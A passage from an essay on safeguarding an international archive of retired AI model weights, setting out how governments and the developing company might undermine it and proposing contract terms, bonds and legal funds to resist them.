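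If copies were already abroad, the government could seize only the copy and any key parts on its own territory. It would have at most two parts, too few to open the archive, and the three parts elsewhere could still open it. The government would need a second country's help either to read the model or to make it unreadable. A powerful government might well get that help by threatening an ally's trade. Choosing host countries that are not all allies of one another would make this harder, though some of them might want to steal the model themselves.

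The government could also investigate panel members' mortgages, cancel the university's grants or freeze the trust's bank accounts. It could refuse to recognise new appointments, but members could stay until their successors took over, so an empty seat would be less of a problem than it was for Israel's commissioner. The trust should keep at least two years' running costs in each host country, so that one frozen account would not close all the vaults.

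Some governments would have a good reason to intervene. If officials discovered that an old model could help terrorists make a new weapon, an archive designed to resist them would be dangerous. The contract should let any host government ask the panel to delete a model and let a court review a refusal. A government that raided the vault instead would be committing a visible breach, though it is unclear whether anyone would protest about an old AI model.

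### An attack by a wealthy company

A company has less need to raid anything, because it controls what goes into the archive. It might hold back some old weights because they could reveal valuable training methods or become evidence in a lawsuit. Anthropic's promise covers publicly released models and, from November 2025, those "deployed for significant internal use". Anthropic decides what counts as significant, so it could keep its most capable research model out of the archive without obviously breaking its promise. The contract should replace "significant" with a numerical threshold, such as use by more than 100 employees, and let the engineer inspect the company's records.

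The company could also hand over an incomplete copy, but the first annual test would probably reveal that. It would be more effective for the company to offer jobs to the engineer or the panel's members, like the one Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar took after leaving Anthropic's trust. A five-year ban on working for the company would reduce this temptation but deter some good candidates, so the trust would have to pay well.

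If a dispute reached court, the company could try to outspend the researchers. In the Buck case, the trust itself paid the various lawyers more than $12 million. A legal fund of $20 million might cover one serious case. The contract could also require the company to pay both sides' costs if it lost.

The bond would have to be large. If the researchers had a 50% chance of detecting a breach and winning in court, a $2 billion bond would deter the company only from breaches worth less than $1 billion to it. Anthropic could afford a bond of that size today, but it has about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, so a future chief executive might want the money back. An independent bank should hold the bond, and the company should not be able to withdraw it.

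The hardest attack to resist would come from the company and the government together. The company could persuade officials that foreign copies threatened national security, and the government could then order it to stop making deposits. The company would say that the law prevented it from keeping its promise, and a court would probably excuse it from paying the bond. The copies already abroad would survive, but the archive would receive no new ones. To discourage this, the contract could require the company to pay the bond to the trust if deposits stopped for any reason, though a government determined to help the company could forbid that payment too.
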